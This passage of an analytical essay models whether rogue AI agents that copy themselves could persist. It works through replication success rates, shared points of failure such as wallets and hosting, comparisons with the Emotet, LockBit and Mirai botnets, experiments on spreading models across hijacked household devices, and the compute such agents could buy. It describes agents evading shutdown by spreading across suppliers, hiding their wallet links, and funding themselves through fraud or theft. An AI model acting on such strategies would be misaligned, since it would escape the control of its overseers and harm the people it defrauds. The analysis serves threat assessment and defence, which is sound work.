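A more recent review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), describes the evidence as speculative and conflicting. It compares the results of Black and colleagues with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which it describes as weak evidence that models can replicate. Black and colleagues used many separate tasks, while Pan and colleagues used fewer, more integrated scenarios. Neither study showed a model copying itself through a realistic series of obstacles without human help.

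A model that usually completes each step of copying itself may still rarely complete the whole series. If a copy requires five steps and the model has a 60% chance of completing each, it completes all five only 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵). At $20 per attempt, a successful copy costs an average of $257 in attempts, plus $168 for its first week. The translation agent could then afford 0.06 copies a day, fewer than the 0.08 it loses, and its lineage would die out.

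A moderate improvement in reliability could turn a lineage that is certain to die out into one that spreads. If the chance of completing each step rose to 90%, the same agent could afford 0.13 copies a day, and its lineage would grow. This calculation ignores that the agent could retry a single failed step, which would help it at either success rate.

### When many copies stop at once

Copies of one agent tend to use the same services and code, so a single decision or fault can stop many of them together. The model so far does not account for this because it treats each removal as a separate event.

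| What the copies share | What could stop them together | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| A stablecoin wallet | The issuer freezing it | Copies with prepaid server time, until it runs out |
| A hosting company | The company closing the account | Copies on other hosts |
| A model seller | The seller refusing their requests | Copies that can switch to another seller |
| A freelance platform | The platform banning the account | Savings, but no new income from that platform |
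| A key service for sealed hardware | The service refusing to release keys | Running copies, until they restart |
| The same code | A bug, or a scam that works on every copy | Copies whose code has changed enough |

Copies of an agent are much more likely to all be lost if they share a wallet. Suppose each wallet has a 50% chance of being frozen in a given year. If ten copies share one wallet, the chance of losing all ten that year is 50%, compared with about one in a thousand if they have separate wallets and the freezes are unrelated.

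Separate wallets may still be traceable to the same agent. A parent agent that pays for its copies leaves a transfer to each of them on the public ledger. Ling and colleagues traced 337 wallets to one funder this way. An issuer with such a list could freeze every address on it.

Occasional mass removals can outweigh steady growth. The lineage that grows by 2% a day would shrink over time if a ban or freeze also removed 90% of its copies every 100 days. Starting from 100 copies, it would grow to about 739 before the removal cut it to 74. It would shrink by roughly a quarter in each cycle, even though births would exceed removals on 99 days out of 100.

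An agent could reduce this risk by spreading its copies across several hosts, currencies and models. But each extra supplier adds set-up costs, and some will charge more than the cheapest one, so diversity lowers the birth rate. Letting copies rewrite their own code would also make them less alike. Qu and colleagues warn that such changes can break abilities an agent already had, so some variants would fail even if no one acted against them.

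### Botnets and ransomware groups

Criminal malware networks can recover after police remove them. Emotet, which spread through infected email attachments from 2014, had infected more than 1.6 million computers when police in several countries took over its command servers in January 2021. The police used those servers to send out an update that removed the malware in April, but Emotet returned that November. Police could disable the whole network at once because it relied on central servers, but enough people and software remained to build another.

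The ransomware group LockBit appeared to recover faster. Police seized 34 of its servers in February 2024 and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Within a week, the group had opened a new website and was threatening victims again. Seizing servers does little lasting damage to a group whose leaders are free and have backups. An agent could recover similarly if one copy survived with a wallet key and enough money to rent a machine.

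The 2016 botnet Mirai consisted of household devices such as routers and cameras. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech cybersecurity professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, recalls in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that people had not thought such devices useful to an attacker. Mirai nevertheless disrupted much of the internet by overloading Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites.

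Internet providers fought Mirai by quarantining infected customers, cutting them off from most of the internet until they cleaned their devices. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that this removed 92% of Mirai in 14 days. The figure probably covers only quarantined customers, not the whole botnet, so it is better evidence that quarantine works than that providers used it widely.

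A rogue agent that rents its machines differs from all three networks because a host can switch it off in seconds, and the agent then loses its prepaid rent and has to find a new seller. A botnet's operator loses almost nothing when a victim cleans one infected camera, and can infect another for free.

### AI on hijacked devices

An agent could try to gain a botnet's advantages by running on hijacked machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested parts of this idea for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They suggest that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices, doubling in number within days, and that such a network would have no central point to shut off.

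Running a model on hijacked devices is much harder than running an ordinary botnet because the model needs so much memory. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that researchers split Gemma 4 26B, an open model, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so they would need about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens. That is more than twice the network delay for a trillion-parameter model on 21 home graphics cards.

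In a separate test, GLM-5.2, a far larger open model with 744 billion parameters, ran on a separate server and tried to spread a much smaller model, rather than a copy of itself, across a network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had deliberately left the devices open, so GLM-5.2 didn't have to break in. Switching off its server would have stopped the spread.

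No model in the tests was both capable enough to complete the process and small enough to run on the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. The experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

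Agents pay no rent for hijacked devices, so speed rather than income limits how often they can start new groups. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, the larger of the small models would take 71 to 150 hours to set itself up. A group of devices working only on this could therefore start about 0.16 to 0.34 new groups a day.

Clearing 92% of devices in 14 days means a removal rate of about 0.18 a day for each device, which falls within that range. A model spread over 15 boxes would be more vulnerable if losing any one box stopped the whole group. The group's removal rate would then be 15 × 0.18 = 2.7 a day, far above its birth rate. To survive, it would have to replace lost boxes quickly or keep spares, and each spare leaves one fewer box for a new copy.

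Even a huge network of this kind would have little computing power. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Kimwolf, a recent botnet, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. A network of about that size could hold some 133,000 copies of a small model, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100s. Renting 40 H100s at $2.35 an hour each costs $2,256 a day, so an agent with money would have little reason to hijack that many devices for their processors.

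Hijacked devices may be more useful for running an agent's framework and storing its keys than for running its model. The agent could instead buy inference from a model company. It would then be hard to remove from the devices, but the company could still stop every copy that used its service.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take the tests. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, finds "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's account. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood is unknown but not zero. Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive in some form, but he thinks a real one would more likely install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere than copy itself whole onto each machine. Those instructions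 would have to come from a more powerful computer, and its owner could turn it off.

The trend is more worrying than the agents' present abilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that each generation of models brings replication closer to working on cheap hardware, and that containment becomes much harder once it does. Most of the defences are old, such as better passwords, software updates and quarantine by internet providers. Bailey expects even rogue agents to struggle against well-secured devices, but Engadget notes that these defences are notoriously hard to implement.

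### A small share of the world's computing

Suppose a lineage did last. People who study autonomous replication disagree about how much it would matter.

Those who worry most point out that many GPUs are privately owned and untracked. Some sellers ask buyers for little information, and an agent could hire people to buy from the others. If its copies worked in small groups that shared nothing, finding one group would not lead investigators to the rest. Hacker networks have survived determined efforts to shut them down for similar reasons. Qu and colleagues argue that even a few such agents could matter.

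Sceptics reply that rogue agents would have far less computing power than lawful companies, and usually weaker models. Growth would also make them easier to find, because more copies would have to rent more machines and sell more work. And if people were frightened enough to slow AI development, they could presumably restrict rogue agents as well.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to. The first group mostly claims that removing every rogue agent would be difficult, and many of its members accept that such agents would not rival a large AI company. The sceptics mostly claim that the agents would remain weak, which could be true even if a few survived for years. The two groups disagree mainly about how much harm a weak but persistent agent could do, and whether it could become strong later.

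The lineage would have far less computing power than lawful users. Its 112 translation agents would spend $2,688 a day in total, enough to rent about 48 H100s. If lawful users had the equivalent of ten million H100s, an illustrative figure, the lineage would have about five for every million of theirs. Halving or doubling the ten million figure would not change the conclusion.

This comparison matters most for tasks in which more computing gives a decisive advantage, such as training a leading model or outcompeting a large company, and much less for fraud. An agent doesn't need more computing than Google to persuade a pensioner to send it her savings, and 112 agents working day and night could contact a great many pensioners. The survey by Allen and colleagues treats unstoppable agents as a possible danger, but calls for research into which threats are realistic and which defences would work.

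A lineage would need much more money to become a serious rival. Renting 1% of the ten million H100s would cost $5.6 million a day, or about $2.1 billion a year. Translation work would not pay for that, but a very large theft might. The $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether that the Binance thieves still held after the freezes would cover the rent for a little over a year.

The lineage would find it harder to spend the stolen money than to steal it. It would need 100,000 H100s, and Akash offered 334 GPUs of all kinds in early 2026. Only large data centres have enough GPUs, and their operators are the sellers most likely to ask who the customer is.
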